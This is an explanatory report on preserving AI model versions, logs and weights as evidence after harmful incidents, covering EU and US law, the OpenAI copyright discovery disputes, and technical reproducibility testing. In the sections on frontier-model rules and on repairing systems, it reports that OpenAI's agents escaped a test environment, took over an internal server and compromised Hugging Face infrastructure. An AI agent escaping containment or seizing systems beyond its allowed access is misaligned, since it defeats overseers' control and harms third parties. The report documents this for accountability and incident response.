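What regulators require before a system is changed depends on the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the EU AI Act in 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that it entered into force on 27 July, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026. However, the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them, apply only from 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

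Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead says that incident reporting will apply from the two later dates. The central bank's view is more convincing because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that sets out which systems are high-risk has been postponed. It is hard to see whom an authority could fine for a missing report before December 2027.

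Many high-risk systems will remain outside the Act for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to those already on the market when Chapter III takes effect only if their design changes significantly after that date. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 73 for years, and a small patch after an incident would probably not change that. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

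The guidance is also unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latvijas Banka still calls it a draft on a page that already reflects the Omnibus. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that the draft contains numerous placeholders. Once the rules apply, according to the firm, a provider that fails to report could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

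If the pharmacy company also sells its assistant in the EU, Article 73 probably won't cover the dangerous doses. Software that recommends doses to professionals is likely to count as a medical device, and paragraph 10 limits reporting for such devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The company would instead report the injury under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Manufacturers must report a safety correction under that regulation before they make it, except in urgent cases, so the company could install its day 3 patch immediately and report it afterwards. But it would have to tell the authorities before performing any investigation that altered the device in a way that might affect the later evaluation of causes.

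### Rules for the largest models

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes this wording from Article 55. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed to European regulators the July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Herbosch argues that similar incidents in future may not be reportable.

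Developers may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 9 of the code, signatories record an incident's chain of events, the model involved, and a root cause analysis that includes the harmful outputs and the inputs that produced them. They keep these records for at least five years, and superseded versions of their model documentation for ten years after release. This documentation can help an expert reconstruct the circumstances of an incident, but the expert would need the old weights to run the model, and the code does not require signatories to keep them.

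The two leading American state laws are similar in this respect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If they redact parts of the safety documents they publish, they must keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed that June also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law closer to California's. Even the June version did not tell developers to keep the version of a model involved in an incident,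 which outsiders would need to repeat a test on it.

None of these laws would apply to the pharmacy company's model. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. Training a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments of text takes roughly 7 × 10²³ operations.

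Regulators can also ask about changes after a developer has made them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and how they changed their safety practices in response. The answers may show the Commission which old versions it would need to see, but asking for information does not by itself preserve those versions.

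### Retention orders and the case of Grok

A regulator can directly address the destruction of evidence with a retention order. In January 2026, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to order X to keep material about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year. X users had used Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs.

It is unclear whether the order covered the model itself. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* describes its scope as all internal documents and data relating to Grok, and CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* also refers to all related data. A broad reading would include weights, since they are data. But neither account mentions them, and the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, explained the order as telling a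 platform to "keep your internal documents". The order's legal basis, Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, is also narrower than the reported wording. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, it allows the Commission to require a platform to retain "all documents" the Commission considers necessary to assess compliance. X could argue that weights are not documents, and that the order went to X, whereas xAI develops the model.

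The order extended one from January 2025 about X's recommender algorithms. According to EUbusiness, X had to preserve documents and information on future changes to the design and functioning of those algorithms. That wording would cover records of each change, but not necessarily a working copy of the system before the change.

X's obligation under the Grok order also ends on 31 December 2026 unless the Commission extends the order again. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the Commission's investigation as still pending on 3 December 2026.

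The Commission's powers expanded in two ways in 2026. In August it designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so the same power now applies to it (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Omnibus also added Article 75a to the AI Act, which lets the AI Office order a company to retain "all data and documents" it deems necessary to assess compliance. This wording covers weights more clearly, and a company that disobeys can be fined. The new power applies to systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and to systems built into designated platforms and search engines. It does not cover AI in products such as medical devices. An order should still name each part of the incident version, because otherwise the company will decide what "data" means.

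### What happens if a defendant cannot disclose the model

The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) may give an injured person in Europe a stronger tool than any of these rules. It treats software and AI systems as products and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) adds that the court may require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form. For a model, that might mean a working installation that the claimant's expert can query.

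If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut that presumption. The claimant does not have to show that the defendant meant to hide anything, so the presumption is easier to obtain than an adverse inference under Rule 37(e) in the United States.

The outcome is less certain when the defendant no longer has the model. The pharmacy company could argue that an overwritten file is not at its disposal, so it has not failed to disclose anything. The directive's literal wording supports this, but the result would be perverse, because a company that deleted the old model would be better off than one that kept it and refused to hand it over. A court might avoid this by treating deletion after a foreseeable claim as a failure to disclose. Michot and Kristensen observe that the directive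 does not define non-compliance with the disclosure obligation and leaves the matter to national laws and courts, so the answer may differ between countries.

Article 10 also gives the claimant a second route that does not depend on this question. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, in particular because of technical complexity, and shows that the defect or link is likely. Logs that establish the 2% failure rate would be strong evidence of that likelihood. The company would then need to rebut the presumption, and the model it overwrote might have been its best evidence.

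A breach of mandatory safety rules can also trigger the presumption, and Michot and Kristensen name the AI Act as a source of such rules. But the rules must be intended to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Altering a system without first telling the authorities would probably not qualify, because paragraph 6 is intended to protect the investigation rather than to keep the patient from harm.

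The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An assistant sold before then remains under the 1985 directive. In May 2026 Michot and Kristensen described the new regime as still awaiting national transposition. If a country is late, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

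### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has repeatedly required companies to destroy models built on data they obtained or used unlawfully. The reasoning is that a company should not keep benefiting from data it had no right to use. In 2021, for example, the FTC ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

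The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how a deletion order can conflict with a damages claim. The chain's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed or searched some of them. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. A customer seeking damages would have needed much the same material to prove how often the system misidentified people like them.

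Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data. European regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains such data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national authorities, concluded that this must be judged case by case. It added that an authority could, where proportionate, order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. On the Board's view, if the pharmacy company fine-tuned its assistant on patients' conversations, a patient's erasure request might apply to the model's weights.

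The GDPR already addresses part of the conflict. The right to erasure does not apply where a company needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. In some circumstances, a person can also ask the company to restrict the data instead of erasing it, which means storing it but mostly not using it. For example, a person can ask for this when the company no longer needs the data but the person needs it for a legal claim. An injured patient could therefore insist that the company keep a model it would prefer to delete.

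### What a sealed copy can and cannot solve

A practical way to reconcile these demands is to preserve the model where the company cannot use it. The company deposits an encrypted copy of the incident version with an independent custodian, and someone else, such as a court-appointed expert, holds the key. A written agreement sets out who may open the copy, for which tests, and when the custodian must destroy it. The company then deletes its own copies and runs a model retrained without the disputed data.

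Sealing a copy of the old model meets most of the purpose of both kinds of rule. The experts can still examine what caused the harm, while the company can no longer profit from the data or expose it to users. It also fits the GDPR's idea of restriction, provided that a claim exists or is reasonably expected and the copy is kept no longer than the claim lasts. A company that seals every old model in case somebody sues would find it much harder to show that this is necessary.

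But an order to delete may forbid keeping even a sealed copy. The Rite Aid settlement required the company to direct third parties to delete the material too, so giving a copy to a custodian would not have avoided the order. Some FTC orders make an exception for information that the company must preserve as evidence in pending litigation. If an order has no such exception, the company should ask the agency or the court to change it before the deadline for deletion, and tell the claimant that the model may be deleted. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law, so an American preservation order does not by itself justify keeping the copy. The company would have to rely on the exception for legal claims, and would face separate restrictions if it sent the copy to the United States.

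Some material cannot go to a private custodian. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so if a training set contained them, only the police or another authorised body could keep it. It is less certain whether the same applies to the weights, because they do not hold the images as files. Storing the weights also seems to fall outside the EU's new ban on AI systems that generate such material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and, like the AI Act's other prohibitions, concerns the marketing and use of a system. However, an expert who ran the model to reproduce the incident could create new illegal images, and would need legal authority beforehand.

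## What disputes over lost AI evidence have shown

The most detailed record so far of a dispute over lost AI evidence comes from copyright litigation. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copying millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other publishers and groups of authors have similar claims before the same federal court in New York. The cases depend largely on how much of the plaintiffs' work OpenAI used in training and how often ChatGPT repeats it to users, which the parties call regurgitation. OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence on both points in its training datasets and its output logs, which are the stored conversations between ChatGPT and its users.

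### The erased search results

At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. The court therefore had it set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled group of computers on which the publishers' experts could search the data. According to Cen and colleagues, the Times had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and search results on one of the two virtual machines disappeared. In November the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased this material.

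OpenAI denies destroying anything. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, it writes that a change the Times had requested to the machine's setup wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive where the experts should not have been storing their searches. It adds that no actual data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again.

Whoever was to blame, the experts lost their work but the training data survived, and a judge applying Rule 37(e) would probably say that further discovery could replace what was lost. That is roughly what happened when OpenAI took on more of the searching, looking for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. An expert who tests a preserved model on the developer's machines could lose work in the same way. Keeping the prompts, settings and results somewhere the developer does not control would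 reduce that risk, if the court's confidentiality rules allow it.

### The order to keep every conversation

The logs were harder to protect because OpenAI continually deleted some of them, for example when users erased their chats. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the evidence disputes in the case, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order covered even conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a legal right to have erased. Days later Wang refused to reconsider the order because she thought it was too early to weigh its burden against its benefit.

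In October Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving logs for listed accounts. Maatman and colleagues conclude that courts will tend to order broad preservation first and let the parties narrow it later. This is a law firm's reading of a single case, but it is consistent with how quickly logs can disappear.

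An order of this kind cannot bring back what a company deleted earlier. In their July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that the company destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. They also allege that it destroyed billions of consumer conversations and compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable. Compression is much less serious than deletion because OpenAI can decompress a log at some expense, so a court might treat the compressed conversations as costly to produce rather than lost.

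The publishers wanted a sample of 120 million conversations but eventually agreed to start with 20 million. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs while the order was in force and so had to replace over a million conversations in the sample. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. Elsewhere in the motion, the publishers put the total at more than two million, but these two figures seem to add up to slightly less.

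Losing even a small share of logs can make a failure rate very uncertain. Suppose 500 of the pharmacy company's 5,000 dosing conversations have been deleted, and the remaining 4,500 contain 90 dangerous answers, a failure rate of 2%. If nobody knows why the 500 were deleted, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.8% (90 in 5,000) to 11.8% (590 in 5,000). Random deletion would probably leave the estimate near 2%, but users do not delete conversations at random. An expert with access to the old model could narrow the range considerably by asking it new dosing questions.

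### The deleted book datasets

OpenAI deleted two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, in the summer of 2022, before any of these lawsuits began. *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Class Plaintiffs, 2025), a brief by the authors who are suing, says that the books came from the pirate library LibGen and that OpenAI consulted its in-house and outside litigation lawyers before deleting the datasets. The brief adds that, by OpenAI's own account, it has deleted no other training datasets.

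Hershberger (2025), in *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets*, reports that OpenAI first gave "non-use" as its reason for the deletion and later argued that all its reasons were privileged, meaning it could keep them confidential as legal advice. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to disclose its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes her as calling them "likely probative of willfulness". Her remark concerned wilful copyright infringement, which can increase damages, and was not a finding of spoliation.

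To prove spoliation, the authors would first have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen a lawsuit in 2022. If OpenAI consulted litigation lawyers before the deletion, that might help the authors, though companies also ask lawyers how to avoid being sued. According to the publishers' motion, the authors intended to file a separate spoliation motion about the books.

The same difficulty could arise if the pharmacy company says it deleted the incident version because nobody was using it. A company that explains its reasons and then claims privilege over them will look evasive. It would do better to have an engineer record the ordinary technical reason at the time of deletion, separately from any legal advice.

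### Claims that data cannot be searched or found

The publishers' main accusation in July 2026 was that OpenAI had been able to search its data all along. They say that staff on an internal project, Project Giraffe, had built tools to find the publishers' articles in training data, and by June 2023 had gathered 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed personal details from them. Yet in May 2025 an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say he contradicted this when they questioned him a second time in April 2026. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because that testimony is largely redacted in the public documents (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

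The court itself has criticized OpenAI. In a March 2026 order quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, Wang found that Monaco had not been properly prepared for his first round of questioning. She also found that a pattern of objections and the resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination" of the company. She ordered OpenAI to hand over the 78 million conversations and 10 million others, but held off on sanctions. At a hearing that February, she had described OpenAI's compliance with the May 2025 order as "an ongoing issue", which is not a finding that it disobeyed the order.

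OpenAI rejects the accusations. Its spokesperson called them "blatantly false allegations", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal response that August, the company accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine in heavily litigated cases. OpenAI had argued earlier that the 78 million conversations were merely copies from the same body of data as the agreed sample.

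Both sides could be partly right. A tool that searches a prepared set of 78 million conversations may be unable to search tens of billions in compressed storage, so Monaco's declaration may have been narrowly accurate. But this would not explain why OpenAI did not plainly tell the court about the smaller set while everyone was working out how to sample the larger one.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to treat substantial regurgitation as established, and to tell the jury so. They argue that OpenAI's false statements show it intended to deprive them of the logs. A finding of intent would allow the harshest measures under Rule 37(e). They also rely on Rule 37(b), which covers disobeyed orders. For that argument, the May 2025 order could be more useful than the general duty to preserve evidence, which had existed since at least December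 2023.

Wang responded to the New York Times's motion for discovery sanctions against OpenAI by telling the parties to propose a schedule for their briefs (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). OpenAI's chronology of the case, as of late November 2026, lists no ruling on the motion. The court had also not decided by 2 November whether it could settle the main copyright questions without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

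OpenAI makes similar accusations against others. It says the Times secretly deleted evidence of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models. In a brief for a separate lawsuit in Texas, OpenAI (2026) accuses X and xAI of destroying communications.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a forensic expert working for the plaintiffs recovered detailed crash data that Tesla had said it did not have. The case concerned a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla running the company's Autopilot software drove through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The expert found the data on the car's Autopilot computer, along with signs that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla later found that copy on its servers, and denied having hidden it deliberately. In August 2025 a jury found the company one-third responsible for the crash and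 awarded $243 million against it.

The expert in *Benavides* could examine a physical computer from the car. An injured patient has no comparable access to the pharmacy company's servers and would need the company's cooperation or a court order. It may still be worth seeking an order quickly, because deleting a file often leaves its contents on the drive until something overwrites them, and an examiner might recover the old weights exactly. Saving a patched model over the old file could make that impossible.

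### How courts have treated requests for access

Evidence that a company withholds is as useless to a claimant as evidence it has destroyed, at least until a judge intervenes. Cen and colleagues reviewed past and pending cases about AI and other automated systems to identify the arguments against disclosure. Those opposing disclosure may argue that access is unnecessary, for instance because a general description of the system is enough or because a human made the real decision. They may also cite trade secrets, users' privacy or technical burden. Together, these arguments can leave a claimant unable to show why access is necessary without information that only access would provide.

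Courts have often accepted such arguments about TrueAllele, a program used in criminal cases to analyse DNA evidence. Cen and colleagues surveyed all 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to its source code, and found that courts refused to compel disclosure in 21. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused, relying partly on published descriptions of the method and on validation studies. A New Jersey court ordered disclosure in *State v. Pickett* (2021), noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies.

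The defence in *Pickett* could also point to a similar program called FST. Another court had ordered the disclosure of its source code, and experts who examined the code found that the program excluded certain genetic data, which was not apparent from the documentation. Later work showed that this exclusion could lead the program to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

The figure of 21 in 24 cannot be used to predict how often courts would refuse access to an AI model, because all the proceedings concerned one program, whose code existed throughout. But the FST example applies more strongly to a language model, since even with the complete training code, an expert could not tell how often the pharmacy assistant recommends a dangerous dose.

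The privacy objection is weaker for weights than for logs, because weights contain no list of conversations, though a model may have memorised some personal data. Trade secrecy is a stronger objection, since anyone who obtains the weights can run the product. A court could address it by letting the claimant's expert test the model in a controlled environment like the OpenAI sandbox. The pharmacy company might also argue that the pharmacist made the final decision. That could limit its liability, but it is a poor reason not to preserve the model until someone has tested what it told the pharmacist.

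### From logs to weights

The record in the OpenAI litigation concerns logs, datasets and messages. The July 2026 motion does not accuse OpenAI of altering or deleting weights, although Cen and colleagues list model versions among the things parties disagree about retaining. The publishers mostly want evidence of ChatGPT's outputs to real users, which only the logs can show.

An injury claim would depend more on the weights. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, a couple allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, encouraged their teenage son's suicide. Saved conversations can show what the chatbot told him, but not whether it would have answered other teenagers the same way or whether a different safeguard would have stopped it.

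In the copyright case, logs also provide evidence of how a system behaved before it was changed. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the 88 million conversations that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce date from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation. They can show how often ChatGPT repeated articles without the filter, whereas an expert who tested it after that change would have been testing it with the filter on.

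An order to preserve model weights should be easier to obtain and obey than the May 2025 order, which required OpenAI to preserve "output log data". OpenAI had to set aside new conversations every day, many of them private, whereas a company can preserve an old model by copying it once. But the order has to name the model, since OpenAI could have overwritten a checkpoint without violating the May 2025 order.

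Claimants should also ask about copies outside the live product. OpenAI had assembled the 78 million conversations for internal testing, and the publishers spent months trying to find out what the set contained. Companies copy models for similar reasons. The pharmacy company's testers may have kept the old version to compare it with the patched one, or an engineer may have made a smaller, lower-precision copy to run on cheaper hardware. A lower-precision copy could give dangerous doses at a slightly different rate from the original, but it would be far better evidence than the patched model alone.

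## Freezing the system and reproducing the behaviour

To preserve an incident version, a company has to save everything that affected the system's answers when the harm occurred. For the pharmacy assistant, that includes:

| What to save | What nobody can test without it |
|---|---|
| Weights and any adapters | How the assistant would have answered questions that are not in the logs. Without the adapter, experts may be testing a base model that never had the fault |
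| Tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into numbered fragments, called tokens) and the template that joins the prompt to the question | Whether the model received the same input |
| Numerical precision | Whether storing the weights with fewer digits, to save memory, caused or worsened the fault |
| System prompt | Whether the operator's instructions led to the dangerous doses |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature | How often pharmacists would have received a dangerous dose |
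| Retrieval database and its search software | Whether a wrong dose came from a document or from the model |
| Tools, such as a dose calculator, and their replies | Whether the assistant passed on another program's mistake |
| Memory, meaning notes the assistant keeps between conversations | Whether an earlier conversation influenced this one |
| Filters | Whether a filter should have stopped the answer |
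| Routing rules, which determine which model handles a request | Which model gave the answer |
| Serving software (the program that runs the model) and type of chip | Whether a software bug or a rounding difference changed the answer |
| Logs of the event | Whether the preserved copy behaves like the original |

Databases and memory change constantly, so the copies should all date from the same moment. If the company makes the copies on day 3, it should also save the record of every change since the harmful conversation, so that an expert can undo those changes. The company cannot copy another firm's online service, such as a drug-interaction checker, and will have to rely on logs of that service's replies.

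The software that serves a model can cause faults that an expert would not find by examining the weights alone. It is easy to overlook because it seems unrelated to what the model has learned. In September 2025, Anthropic traced weeks of degraded answers from its Claude models to three bugs in the infrastructure that ran them.

At two bytes per weight, the pharmacy model takes up 16 gigabytes. A frontier model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a consumer drive. Running the larger model is harder, since it takes roughly a dozen data-centre chips just to hold the weights in memory. For AI agents, the disks of the computers they worked on may need the most storage. The July 2026 experiments in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them had used 10 gigabytes of disk each, a full copy would take up 200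 terabytes, a hundred times as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. A company in that position could reasonably keep the disks of the agents involved in the incident and a sample of the rest.

### Repairing and preserving at once

Preserving the old version need not delay a repair by more than an hour or so, if the company works in this order:

1. Copy the incident version. If the assistant is still recommending dangerous doses, the company should first switch it off or block dosing questions, neither of which alters the weights. Sixteen gigabytes then takes a few minutes to copy.
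2. Seal the copy. The company puts it in storage that nobody can overwrite, keeps a second copy elsewhere, and computes a hash of each file so that it can later show that nothing has changed. The engineers who write the patch should not hold the only key.
3. Record who copied what, when and from which machine, along with anything they could not save and why.
4. Notify whoever needs to know, such as the company's lawyers, its model supplier and any known claimant. Regulators may also require notice, as Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems.
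5. Patch the assistant, saving the new weights as a new file with its own version number.

OpenAI did something similar when it discovered that its agents had taken over Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, responders opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July 2026, took the compromised installation offline, preserved its storage and had a rebuilt installation running within six hours.

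Preserved files also helped OpenAI discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had deleted the agents' files during the clean-up, it might have taken longer to make the connection.

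Freezing the models took longer. OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family mainly responsible by 23 July, but it later identified another checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. A developer with many experimental checkpoints needs an up-to-date list of them, or it may freeze the wrong one. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines, and in describing this step it does not mention copying their disks first. If it made no copies, any traces that existed only on those disks are gone.

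### Why a faithful copy may give a different answer

Even if the company has saved everything, an expert who types in the pharmacist's exact question may get a different answer. This is usually because the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. If the logs include the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, an expert can repeat those choices. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token instead of choosing at random.

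A model can give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the probabilities the model computes for one user's question. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks.

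Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers then diverged further because each continued from its own wording. The difference in birthplace wording is harmless, but such a difference would matter much more if the almost equally likely options were 5 and 50 milligrams.

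The researchers then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This made the system slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the same size as the pharmacy assistant, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea.

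Experts should use such a mode for their own tests, so that the other side can check a result by repeating it. But it may not reproduce the original answer, because the assistant presumably ran in ordinary mode on the day of the harm, in a batch whose size nobody recorded. A different chip or software version can also change the result, even when each gives consistent answers on its own.

If the preserved assistant does not repeat one particular answer, that is weak evidence that the copy is wrong and even weaker evidence that the log is false. Comparing how often the copy and the original fail is more informative. The experts should run the copy at the original temperature and vary the random seed, because the pharmacists never used the assistant at a temperature of zero.

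### Testing for a rare failure

Suppose the experts hold 300 dosing conversations with the preserved assistant and get six dangerous answers, then hold 300 with the patched one and get none. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the patch made no difference. In that case, the six failures would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 600 conversations. The probability that all six would come from the old version is

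(300/600) × (299/599) × (298/598) × (297/597) × (296/596) × (295/595) ≈ 0.015.

It would be just as surprising if all six came from the patched version, so the two-sided test doubles this probability to about 0.03, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Three hundred conversations with each version is barely enough. If the old assistant had failed five times instead of six, the p-value would have been 0.06. If its true failure rate is 2% and the patched version never fails, there is a 44% chance that the experts will see five or fewer failures and miss a real improvement. With 600 conversations each, that chance falls to about 2%.

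If the company kept only the patched assistant, the experts have only the second result, zero failures in 300 conversations. An assistant that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing no failures in 300 conversations, so the experts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. (The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations.) To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. At the speeds Thinking Machines measured, one chip could produce that many short answers in under three minutes, but a pharmacist would need far longer to judge which were dangerous.

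Zero failures in 300 test conversations does not prove that the patched assistant is safe. If it still fails once in 200 conversations, there is a 22% chance that 300 conversations would show no failures. At 100,000 dosing conversations a month, that rate would produce an average of 500 dangerous answers. The result is also not evidence about the version that harmed the patient.

Comparing the two versions gives stronger evidence, but does not show which change made the difference. The company may have altered the system prompt on the same day as the weights. If the experts have both complete versions, they can separate the two effects by running the old weights with the new prompt and the new weights with the old prompt. Even then, they could not conclude that the patch erased the behaviour from the weights, because it may only have made the behaviour harder to trigger.

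All of these calculations assume that the conversations are independent and resemble those in which the assistant is used. If the fault affects only children's doses of one drug, 300 general questions may include just two or three that could reveal it. Asking ten questions 30 times each would be little better, since that would mostly show how the assistant handles those ten questions. The experts should take their questions from the logs if they can, and agree on the questions and the definition of a dangerous answer before the first run. Otherwise either side could keep trying new sets of questions until one produced the result it wanted. Whoever grades the answers should not know which version produced them.

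### When a vendor controls the model

A company that rents its model through an API cannot save the weights, and can test the old version only while the vendor still offers it. A claimant has even less control. Cen and colleagues point out that a developer that is not a party to the lawsuit has stronger protection against being forced to give access.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises customers at least six months' notice before a generally available model shuts down, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for released models. If the vendor announced a retirement on day 10, when the claim letter arrived, six months' notice would run out about a week before the experts begin work on day 200, and 60 days' notice would run out on day 70.

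OpenAI may give less notice before shutting down a model if safety or compliance concerns require it. The exception makes sense for users, but the company might use it to withdraw a model early when that model has just hurt someone. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. An operator facing a claim should ask about this option at once, run its tests while the model is still available, and ask the vendor in writing to keep the weights.

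Customers who adapt a vendor's model can lose their adaptations as well as the base model. OpenAI lets customers use their fine-tuned models only until it retires the base models. It also scheduled two services to shut down on 30 November 2026, one for storing reusable prompts and one on which customers ran their own tests. It told customers to move their prompts into their own code. A pharmacy company that had kept its only copy of the system prompt in the prompt service could have lost it without changing anything itself.

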